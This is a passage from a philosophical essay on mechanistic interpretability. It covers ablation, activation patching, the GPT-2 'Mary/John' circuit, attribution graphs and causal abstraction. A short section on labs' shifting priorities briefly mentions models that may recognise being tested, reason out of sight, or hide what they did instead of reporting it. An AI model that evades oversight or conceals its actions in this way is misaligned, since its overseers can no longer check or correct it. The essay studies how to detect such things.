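Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine describing a language model completely as one enormous mathematical function made of all its layers. They think this description alone would be "useless" for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for trying to settle questions about a model's mechanisms by saying that it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next word.

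Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about a single run. A record of every calculation the network performs on an input is a formal proof that the input leads to the output. They call this record the "straightforward explanation", but say it usually isn't a good one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The record is a derivation from starting conditions and exact rules, much like what philosophers once thought an explanation had to be. Unlike a derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow, it follows the order of causes, so when it isn't a good explanation, there must be another reason.

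An ontic theorist can object that the record includes too much. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "Paris" rather than "Rome". By Craver and Kaplan's standard, the explanation should leave out anything in the record that would have been the same either way. The weights determine which factors matter, since anyone can change a number and run the model again. But someone still has to find those factors among billions of others, and their standard doesn't make that search easier.

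Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even large weights can be irrelevant. This would be a difficulty even if researchers had identified a model's features perfectly. A model has more features than independent channels to carry them, so features have to share channels. As a result, two features that never occur together in real text can be strongly connected. Such a connection looks like part of a mechanism but doesn't contribute to the model's behaviour. Turner and colleagues call connections "interference weights" if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Harmful ones also show why the contrast matters, because a connection that contributes nothing to a model's correct answers may explain one of its mistakes.

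An epistemic theorist can say instead that the full description fails because nobody can understand it. On this view, the numbers don't become an explanation until someone turns them into an account people can follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi lean this way when they say that the best explanation depends on people's existing concepts and their goals. Someone who needs a guarantee that a model is safe may need a more precise account than someone who only wants to steer its behaviour.

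Millière and Buckner's example doesn't decide between these views, because the full description both includes irrelevant details and is impossible to follow. A better test would remove everything irrelevant to one behaviour and suppose a million numbers remained, still too many for anyone to follow. Craver would say they describe a complete explanation, and Bokulich would deny it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry about this possibility. They define "alien concepts" as concepts that matter to a network's computation but that humans could never understand. They conjecture that, given good explanations and enough time, humans can understand most or all of what is important to the behaviour of such networks. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" and offer no argument for it, but they think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weaker version, with "most" rather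 than "all", is true.

### Narrower aims

Two leading teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability", which tries to solve particular problems in making advanced AI safe. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited as an influence Anthropic's research on whether one of its Claude models could tell that it was being tested.

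Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research on what models are doing at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Another is that people investigating misbehaviour need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act that way.

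These reasons concern urgency and usefulness, so they don't show that a complete account is impossible. The change also brings the two teams closer to the new mechanists in one respect. A language model, like the worm, seems to have no single mechanism, only mechanisms for the things it does. The question "How does this model work?" therefore doesn't specify a phenomenon to explain. Researchers can start to ask which parts are relevant once they have a question such as "Why did it hide what it had done rather than report it?", which includes both a phenomenon and a foil.

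Some researchers remain ambitious. Cammarata, who led the study of curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believed. Cammarata originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. After improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, most neurons seemed to have one main function.

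Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures for language models depend on what counts as "one thing", for example whether similar idioms in two languages count as the same. If the hypothesis is right, researchers may not need sparse autoencoders to find a network's parts. They would still need to find which neurons contribute to a given behaviour, because a neuron's label describes only what activates it. PVM, for example, responds to touch, but the worm doesn't need it to escape.

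## Testing the parts of a network for relevance to a behaviour

Researchers find out which parts of a model contribute to a behaviour by changing something inside the model and seeing whether the output changes. Their two main techniques are ablation, which removes a part's contribution, and activation patching, which replaces it with the contribution the same part made on another input. Both closely resemble experiments biologists do on worms.

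### Ablating, patching and recording

Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and predicts "Mary". A researcher wants to know whether a certain attention head helps it do this. In activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher overwrites some of the model's activations with ones saved from a different input. This usually takes three runs:

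1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupt run, it reads a similar sentence that lacks the crucial information, such as one with three different names.
3. In the patched run, the researcher repeats one of these runs but gives the head its activation from the other, lets the later layers recompute, and measures the change in the output.

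*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. "Noising" puts a corrupt activation into the clean run to test whether the part is necessary for the answer. "Denoising" puts a clean activation into the corrupt run to test whether the part is sufficient to restore the answer.

Ablation works like noising, but researchers may set the activation to zero, replace it with its average over many sentences, copy it from another sentence ("resampling"), or replace it with a constant trained to disturb the model as little as possible.

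These techniques correspond to the three experiments in the test that Craver and colleagues proposed in 2021:

| Experiment | On a worm | On a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part, supply the input, observe the output (CR1i) | Silence ALML and stroke the head | Ablate the head and supply the sentence |
| Stimulate the part, observe the output (CR1e) | Excite ALML with light | Patch the head's clean activation into the corrupt run |
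| Supply the input, record the part (CR2*) | Stroke the head and record from ALML | Supply the sentence and record what the head does |

Networks suit this test better than worms in that their background conditions can be kept the same. Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample relied on combining experiments from different background conditions. A worm's condition changes from moment to moment, but a researcher can run all three experiments on a network using the same sentence, with every other value in the network starting out the same.

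Noising and denoising experiments can give different results for a part that contributes to the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) classifies connections in circuits as AND, OR and ADDER gates, and combines the two methods to tell them apart. Suppose two heads feed an OR gate, so either can produce the answer. Ablating one changes nothing, but patching one into the corrupt run restores the answer. With an AND gate, ablating one head destroys the answer, but patching in one head doesn't restore it. With an ADDER gate, each head supplies a share of the effect, and both experiments detect it. A head in an OR gate therefore fails CR1i and a head in an AND gate fails CR1e, although the model uses both. This is a problem only if the 2021 test is treated as necessary for relevance, and Craver and colleagues don't treat it that way.

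### Does a forced activation match a natural one?

The 2021 test also includes the Matching condition, which requires the activity in the bottom-up experiments to resemble the activity recorded when the system works normally. In an ablation, the replacement value can have effects of its own, even though ablation seems to meet the condition easily by removing the recorded activity. If a head contributes the same amount on every sentence, later parts may depend on that amount. Setting it to zero could then ruin the model's predictions even though the head carries no information about who received the drink. Matching should therefore cover the replacement value as well as the activity it replaces.

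Copying an activation from a real sentence avoids impossible values for that part, but it can still create an impossible combination of values. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a model's natural activations are pairs of numbers within a distance of 1 of the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle.

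Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless, because it may not affect later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, and the intervention may then produce the expected answer through that pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this could happen by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models' behaviour stayed the same. Liu and Chen then used a method that searches for the activation pattern whose replacement best changes the answer. On a task that involved choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways, at least for the kinds of pathway that pushed individual neurons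 outside their normal range. Checking how unusual the patched activation looked did not reliably expose these false successes.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the same problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one search for ways to change whether a verb was singular or plural while avoiding the activations most likely to carry that information. The low figures aren't conclusive, because Liu and Chen's detector often misses pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range. Still, the risk seems greatest when researchers search for an intervention that works, rather than copying a whole head's output from another sentence.

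### The circuit that chooses "Mary"

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each and was already far smaller than the leading models of the time. The behaviour was indirect object identification, which means naming the recipient at the end of sentences like the one about the drink. A simple way to do this is to find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

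Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using "path patching". This changes a head's effect on chosen later parts while freezing the other heads, so that a direct effect doesn't get mixed up with effects that pass through them. They found 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
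| Duplicate Token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers stop working |

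The evidence for the Name Movers includes both recordings and interventions. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name, and replacing their output made the model favour that name much less. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time for the Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

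They tested the S-Inhibition heads by patching in misleading signals. These heads pass on where the repeated name first appeared and, less importantly, which name it is. If *p* is 1 when the position signal is right and −1 when it is reversed, and *t* is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other person's name, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is roughly:

preference = 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*

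With the position reversed and the name left alone, the formula gives −1.32, so the model should prefer "John". The measured value was −0.99. As in experiments that excite a worm's touch neurons with light, the researchers controlled the output by driving a part in the middle of the process.

### Why "Mary" rather than "John"?

The preference in this formula is a *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary" and found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

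This measure supplies a foil, the incorrect name. If a part raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by two points each, the difference between them doesn't change, so the part scores zero. The measure therefore tends to leave out parts that lead the model to produce a name at all. Those parts would matter if we were asking why the model produces a name rather than a word like "the", because it gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and almost all the rest went to words other than the two names.

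The comparison sentences exclude more parts. Wang and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each head's activation with its average on sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This preserves whatever the two kinds of sentence have in common, such as the grammar of giving, but removes the information that one name occurs twice. In Craver and Kaplan's terms, Wang and colleagues looked for the factors relevant to one contrast and left out anything that would be the same either way.

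Zero ablation doesn't have this effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows why for a simple model in which a part with activation *a* adds *βa* to the output. Patching from sentence A into sentence B changes the output by *β*(*a*_A − *a*_B), whereas zero ablation changes it by −*βa*_B. If *β* is 2 and *a* is 5 on both sentences, patching changes nothing but zero ablation lowers the output by 10. Patching therefore measures how much a part contributes to the difference in output between two inputs, while zero ablation measures its total contribution.

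A badly chosen foil can bring irrelevant parts into the explanation. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the two prompts to have the same format and length and to differ only in the information under study. If they also differed in length, a part that responds to length might seem to help choose the name.

Even for this contrast, the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues kept the model's other main type of layer, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), running throughout. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little damage, but ablating all of these together left the model unable to do the task.

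### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and *F*(*C*) is that of the circuit with all other heads ablated.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's score to be close to the model's. The model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 less, which is 87% of the model's score. But a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers differed from the model by only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation, even though it omits heads that affect the output.

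Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when researchers damage both in the same way. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit, this difference should be small:

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

If a model has two parallel routes to an answer and a proposed circuit includes only one, removing that route disables the circuit while the model still succeeds. Removing the same parts from both can expose such gaps, but there are too many sets of parts to test them all. Wang and colleagues' circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched step by step for the most damaging set, they found differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The model evidently had ways of choosing the name that the circuit didn't capture.

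Minimality requires every head to make a difference. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, after removing that set, also removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the original. This is a fairly weak requirement, because it shows that each head matters in some damaged version of the circuit, but not necessarily in the undamaged model.

Completeness and minimality together come close to Craver and Kaplan's "all and only the relevant factors", and the circuit fell well short on completeness. But the circuit did lead to a successful prediction. Since the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. In sentences that mentioned Mary again before John gave her the milk, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra mention was of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues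 acknowledge that people could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

### Changing the comparison or the ablation

A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the parts outside it. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, retested the 26 heads on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the model's average logit difference. The circuit scored 0.956 with average activations, 0.906 with trained constants and 0.644 with activations copied from other sentences. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers say how they ablated the rest of the model.

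Zhang and colleagues also examined the 884 of 100,000 sentences in which the model chose the wrong name. With average activations, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the sentences the model got wrong, the circuit gave the right answer. The circuit therefore explains why the model says "Mary" rather than "John" much better than it explains why the model sometimes says "John" rather than "Mary".

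In a new test, letting more heads contribute at particular words (63 additions) raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Similar additions chosen at random never raised agreement on errors above 41.3%. Some of the added heads carried information about the object that changed hands. When Zhang and colleagues made those heads pass on information about a "snack" instead of the object in the sentence, such as a bone, the right answer returned in 107 of the 137 newly explained errors. The object therefore helps explain some of the failures, even though it has no role in the simple procedure for finding the repeated name.

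The choice of comparison input doesn't always change the basic mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied how ESM-3, a model trained on proteins, detects repeated stretches of amino acids. Different ways of altering the repeats gave circuits of different sizes, but all the circuits shared a core. Changing the wording of a prompt can matter more. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates within tasks such as indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had averaged their results for that task over 15 templates. "Indirect object identification" may therefore be too broad a description of the phenomenon, though circuits that look different can carry out the same computation.

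Most patching experiments change one part at a time. A head that changes the logit difference by 0.5 when patched alone might have a larger or smaller effect once an earlier head has changed too. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that patching single parts generally can't detect such a difference. They tested for it directly at one connection in the Mary and John circuit, by changing an S-Inhibition head and checking whether a Name Mover's effect on the output stayed the same. The effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They call this result exploratory, but it supports adding up separate measurements for this connection only.

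### The heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers when they ablated all three Name Movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun copying the name, and one of the Negative Name Movers had even begun to promote it. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout is the cause. This training method randomly disables parts of a network, which favours networks that still work when parts are missing. Later researchers found similar compensation elsewhere and called it the "Hydra effect".

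Ablation is a poor measure of how much a part normally contributes, because other parts can compensate for its loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare ablation to experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The result of such an intervention depends on how the rest of the system reacts as well as on the part itself. Path patching reduces this problem by freezing the other attention heads so that they can't compensate, which is much harder to do with the parts of a living organ.

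Whether the backup heads count as components depends on the theory of constitutive relevance. Craver's 2007 conditions require only that some change to the part change the whole, and that some change to the whole change the part. Forcing a backup head to write "John" strongly enough would presumably change the answer, so a backup head that also responds to the sentence would count as relevant. Matched experiments are stricter because the forced activity has to resemble the head's normal activity. Ablating a backup head in an undamaged model changes little, so the head may fail CR1i, which would leave its relevance undecided.

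The test gives the same result for a kidney, but the cases differ. Both kidneys normally work, while a backup head is more like a spare wheel. If a component must lie on the process that leads from input to output, a backup head belongs to the undamaged model's mechanism only to the extent that some of the influence on the answer already passes through it. If a component need only lie on a possible causal path, the backup heads belong whether or not the model is using them.

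On the No De-Coupling theory, a phenomenon should never change without a change in its constituents. Once the Name Movers are out of action, altering the backup heads changes the answer while the Name Movers stay the same. The Name Movers alone therefore can't account for the choice of name, and the theory has a reason to add the backups. Regularity theories can reach the same conclusion. Let *N* and *B* mean that the Name Movers and the backup heads are intact, *E* that the earlier heads are, and *P* that the model prefers "Mary". Then, roughly:

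*P* ↔ (*N* ∧ *E*) ∨ (*B* ∧ *E*)

But *B* belongs in the formula only if the data include runs with the Name Movers ablated. In the undamaged model *N* always holds, so the second half of the formula is unnecessary.

Much of this disagreement comes from leaving the phenomenon vague. The backup heads contribute little to the undamaged model's choice of "Mary" over "John", but they are central to why it still chooses "Mary" after its Name Movers are removed. Wang and colleagues used damaged models to test for completeness, so they were in effect explaining both the original choice and its persistence after damage.

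### Attribution graphs

Ablating heads one at a time is slow, and a head may have several functions. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a different approach and demonstrated it on an 18-layer language model. The researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. They then drew an attribution graph for a particular prompt, showing how the features affected one another and the output.

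The transcoder imitates the MLPs imperfectly, so the graph also needs "error nodes" to supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. *circuit-tracer*, a software package for making such graphs, calculates the direct effect of each active feature, error node and input word on the other features and on the possible outputs.

A graph's completeness score is the share of its nodes' inputs that come from features or words rather than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The stricter "replacement" score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the words rather than at error nodes. Suppose 80% of the influence on an answer comes from one feature, and that feature gets half its input from the words and half from an error node. Then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the influence on the answer can be traced through that feature back to the words.

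A completeness score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the graph contains 90% of the relevant parts. An error node shows that something is missing but not what it does, and the missing part might be the one that determines the answer. The score also doesn't depend on a foil. A feature that raises "Mary" and "John" equally can be prominent in a graph for "Mary", even though it is irrelevant to why the model chose one over the other. Researchers can check a graph by changing its features in the original model, but this raises the problem of matching again. Grant and colleagues note that some such experiments have multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

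The original graphs also treated the model's attention patterns as fixed. They could show a head moving information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the source word. In the Mary and John sentence, the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend, so a graph with fixed attention could show "Mary" being copied to the output, but not why the model copied "Mary" rather than "John".

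Researchers have since tried to fill this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these interactions to the graphs. The research group OpenMOSS went further with "Complete Replacement Models", which use interpretable features for attention as well as for the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, can draw these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and list the pairs of features that led an attention feature to attend to a particular word. Such a list could help show how a repeated "John" directs attention to "Mary", if the replacement for attention reproduces that step accurately.

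## When several mechanisms fit the same network

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how a neural network performs an algorithmic task. A year later Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained the same network by a different mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations* that each account looked valid, although the two are inconsistent. If incompatible accounts pass the same tests, passing them doesn't show that either account describes the actual mechanism. Missing data doesn't explain the disagreement, since researchers can inspect every number in the network.

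### Causal abstraction

Much of the research on this problem uses causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a network's internal workings.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm that solves it has two intermediate variables. *B*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, *B*₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the answer is "yes" when *B*₁ = *B*₂.

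Geiger and colleagues also describe a small hand-built network that solves the puzzle, with each object represented by 0 or 1. Two of its neurons compare the second pair, *x*₃ and *x*₄. One has the value max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and the other max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃), so their values are equal only if the pair matches. This gives a mapping from the network to the algorithm, in which *B*₂ is 1 when the two values are equal and 0 when they differ.

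Suppose a researcher tests the mapping on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no", and the two neurons have the values 0 and 1. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 1, 1, 1, where both neurons are 0, and patches those values into the first run. This corresponds to setting *B*₂ to 1 in the algorithm, which changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". The network's answer also changes to "yes", so the two agree. The proportion of such swaps on which the network and algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

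Trained networks are seldom this tidy. In a network that had learned the puzzle, researchers couldn't match *B*₁ and *B*₂ to separate groups of neurons. They found a match only after rotating the activations, that is, describing a layer by weighted sums of its neurons' values. Describing the worm's VA and VB neurons by the sum and difference of their activities is a similar change of variables.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

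Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They kept the behaviour and the standards of explanation fixed. They counted two explanations as incompatible if one gave a different algorithm from the other or placed the same algorithm in a different part of the network.

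They began by looking for circuits. When they deleted everything outside a chosen subset of the network, 85 different subsets still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Even one neuron can allow more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron simply adds the two inputs:

| Inputs | Activation | If 1 or more counts as "on" | If only 2 counts as "on" |
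|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | on |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. Such choices multiply the number of interpretations a circuit can have. Méloux and colleagues found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, and more than 45,000 across all the circuits.

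They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network that matched it. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, yet found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

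These totals probably overstate the conflict. The circuits didn't have to be minimal, so some may differ only in irrelevant parts. Finding the same algorithm in two places may mean that the network contains a spare copy. But neither point explains how two different algorithms could both pass the interchange test perfectly.

### Mappings that fit anything

The interchange test becomes much weaker if researchers may transform the activations in any way they like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect mapping then exists between any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's steps, that each layer has states leading to every possible output and, most importantly, that every input leaves each layer in a different state.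 A complicated enough mapping can then work like a codebook. For every state it lists the values of the algorithm's variables, and for every swap it supplies a state from which the network produces the required answer.

Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. They tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like the one about Mary and John. In the algorithm they tested, one variable records the order in which the names recur, which determines the answer. With a flexible, non-linear mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights. A model that can't identify the recipient has no mechanism for doing so, so the success must have come from the mapping.

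Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago. They argued that if implementing a program requires only some mapping between its states and a physical system's, almost anything implements almost any program. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the mapping to preserve causal and counterfactual relations. Geiger and colleagues accept that Sutter and colleagues' result shows this requirement isn't enough.

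### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can check whether different methods of analysis lead to the same one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit-finding software on GPT-2 small, again to explain its choice of "Mary" over "John", using 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Just under half produced a usable circuit. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement of which layers were mainly responsible and how many parts were involved, of the kind a company might file with a regulator.

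Two statements chosen at random differed 73% of the time. The most common one attributed the behaviour to many parts, mainly in the early layers, and the next most common attributed it to a few parts, mainly in the late layers. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. Even when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements differed 27% of the time. For random circuits of the same size, the figure was 38%, so the software did better than chance.

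Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with common words also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, most of the circuits shared a core that recovered at least 99% of their performance. As a check, they trained other networks to use two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

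The two studies don't contradict each other. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and repeated one method, whereas Mahale changed the method. Together, the studies suggest that different-looking circuits can perform the same computation, but that people can't assume they do without testing them.

Redundancy can also look like a conflict between explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models questions with an intermediate step, such as one about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. Patching in the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate step often made the models answer "France" instead of "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common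 could each change it alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident.

The neurons' effects mostly added up, so two subsets could each have a large enough combined effect to change the answer. These subsets are therefore not rival mechanisms, and a report that names only one would be incomplete, but not false.

### When two interpretations are the same

Before deciding that two explanations conflict, we need to know whether they differ in more than wording. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence from samples.

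Given two models, they make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. The score is 0 if this is always the case and 1 if it is the case only half the time, as would be expected by chance.

They tested this on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting algorithm with a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method detected degrees of similarity as well as exact matches. On the Mary and John task, GPT-2 and Pythia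 models scored 0.13 when compared with each other, against 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits.

This is good evidence that whether networks share an algorithm can be independent of how anyone describes them. But the method compares models, so it can't decide between two accounts of one model. To make the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva also had to rely on earlier researchers' claims about which parts were irrelevant.

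### Restricting the mappings

The simplest response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In their experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a complex non-linear mapping was nearly perfect from the start. We can also expect linear mappings to work because information that is easy to extract by weighted sums should be easy for the next layer to use.

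But some networks store information in other ways. Small networks trained to repeat sequences can represent a symbol by the direction of a pattern of activity and its place in the sequence by the pattern's size. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large language model. Sutter and colleagues found the linear restriction intuitively attractive but could not justify it formally. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, which suggests that the mapping was performing part of the computation. The restriction also doesn't rule out the rival explanations in the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues found them without rotating anything.

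Geiger and colleagues suggest a better restriction, that an explanation of a network should predict what it does with inputs that nobody used to find the mapping. They accept that a system can easily count as implementing an algorithm, but deny that every implementation explains much. In the same way, a child who solves the puzzle about pairs by comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the results should also succeed with new objects, such as arrows pointing up or down. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear mapping on names it had not been trained on, it failed.

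An ontic theorist can welcome this test, because a mapping that matches how the network really works should keep succeeding on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues conclude, more pragmatically, that the right restriction depends on what people want to explain. Someone does have to decide which new inputs matter, but that choice specifies the phenomenon to be explained. Whether a mapping succeeds on those inputs is still a fact about the network.

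### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the one that is simpler or explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn such preferences into a framework of "explanatory virtues" for interpretability. Besides accuracy, these virtues include simplicity, success on new data, unification of many observations, and appeal to general principles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard them as signs that an explanation is true, not just as conveniences.

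One virtue, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is being "hard to vary". They score an explanation *E* by how probable it makes the data, minus a penalty for complexity:

score(*E*) = log P(data | *E*) − complexity(*E*)

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise its score. If the score uses base-2 logarithms and measures complexity in bits, a change that adds 10 bits raises the score only if it makes the data more than 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as probable. This discourages people from patching a failed explanation with special cases. But several very different explanations can be hard to vary at once, because each can score higher than all its close neighbours.

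Simplicity isn't a reliable way to choose between explanations either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

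Ayonrinde and Jaburi find "compact proofs" the most promising method. It uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Checking every input would give the exact figure but require an enormous calculation. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof, with a figure nearly as high. The method therefore favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

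If the virtues are signs of truth, using them to choose between mechanisms is consistent with an ontic view of relevance. There is some reason to trust simplicity, since trained networks seem to tend towards compact solutions. But the sparsest account can omit parts that matter, as the smaller version of GPT-2's circuit for choosing "Mary" did. If people prefer the smaller circuit because it is easier to understand, they are applying an epistemic standard. It can be hard to tell which of these reasons people have for preferring an explanation, as Illari argued about science generally.

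### Several contrasts, several explanations

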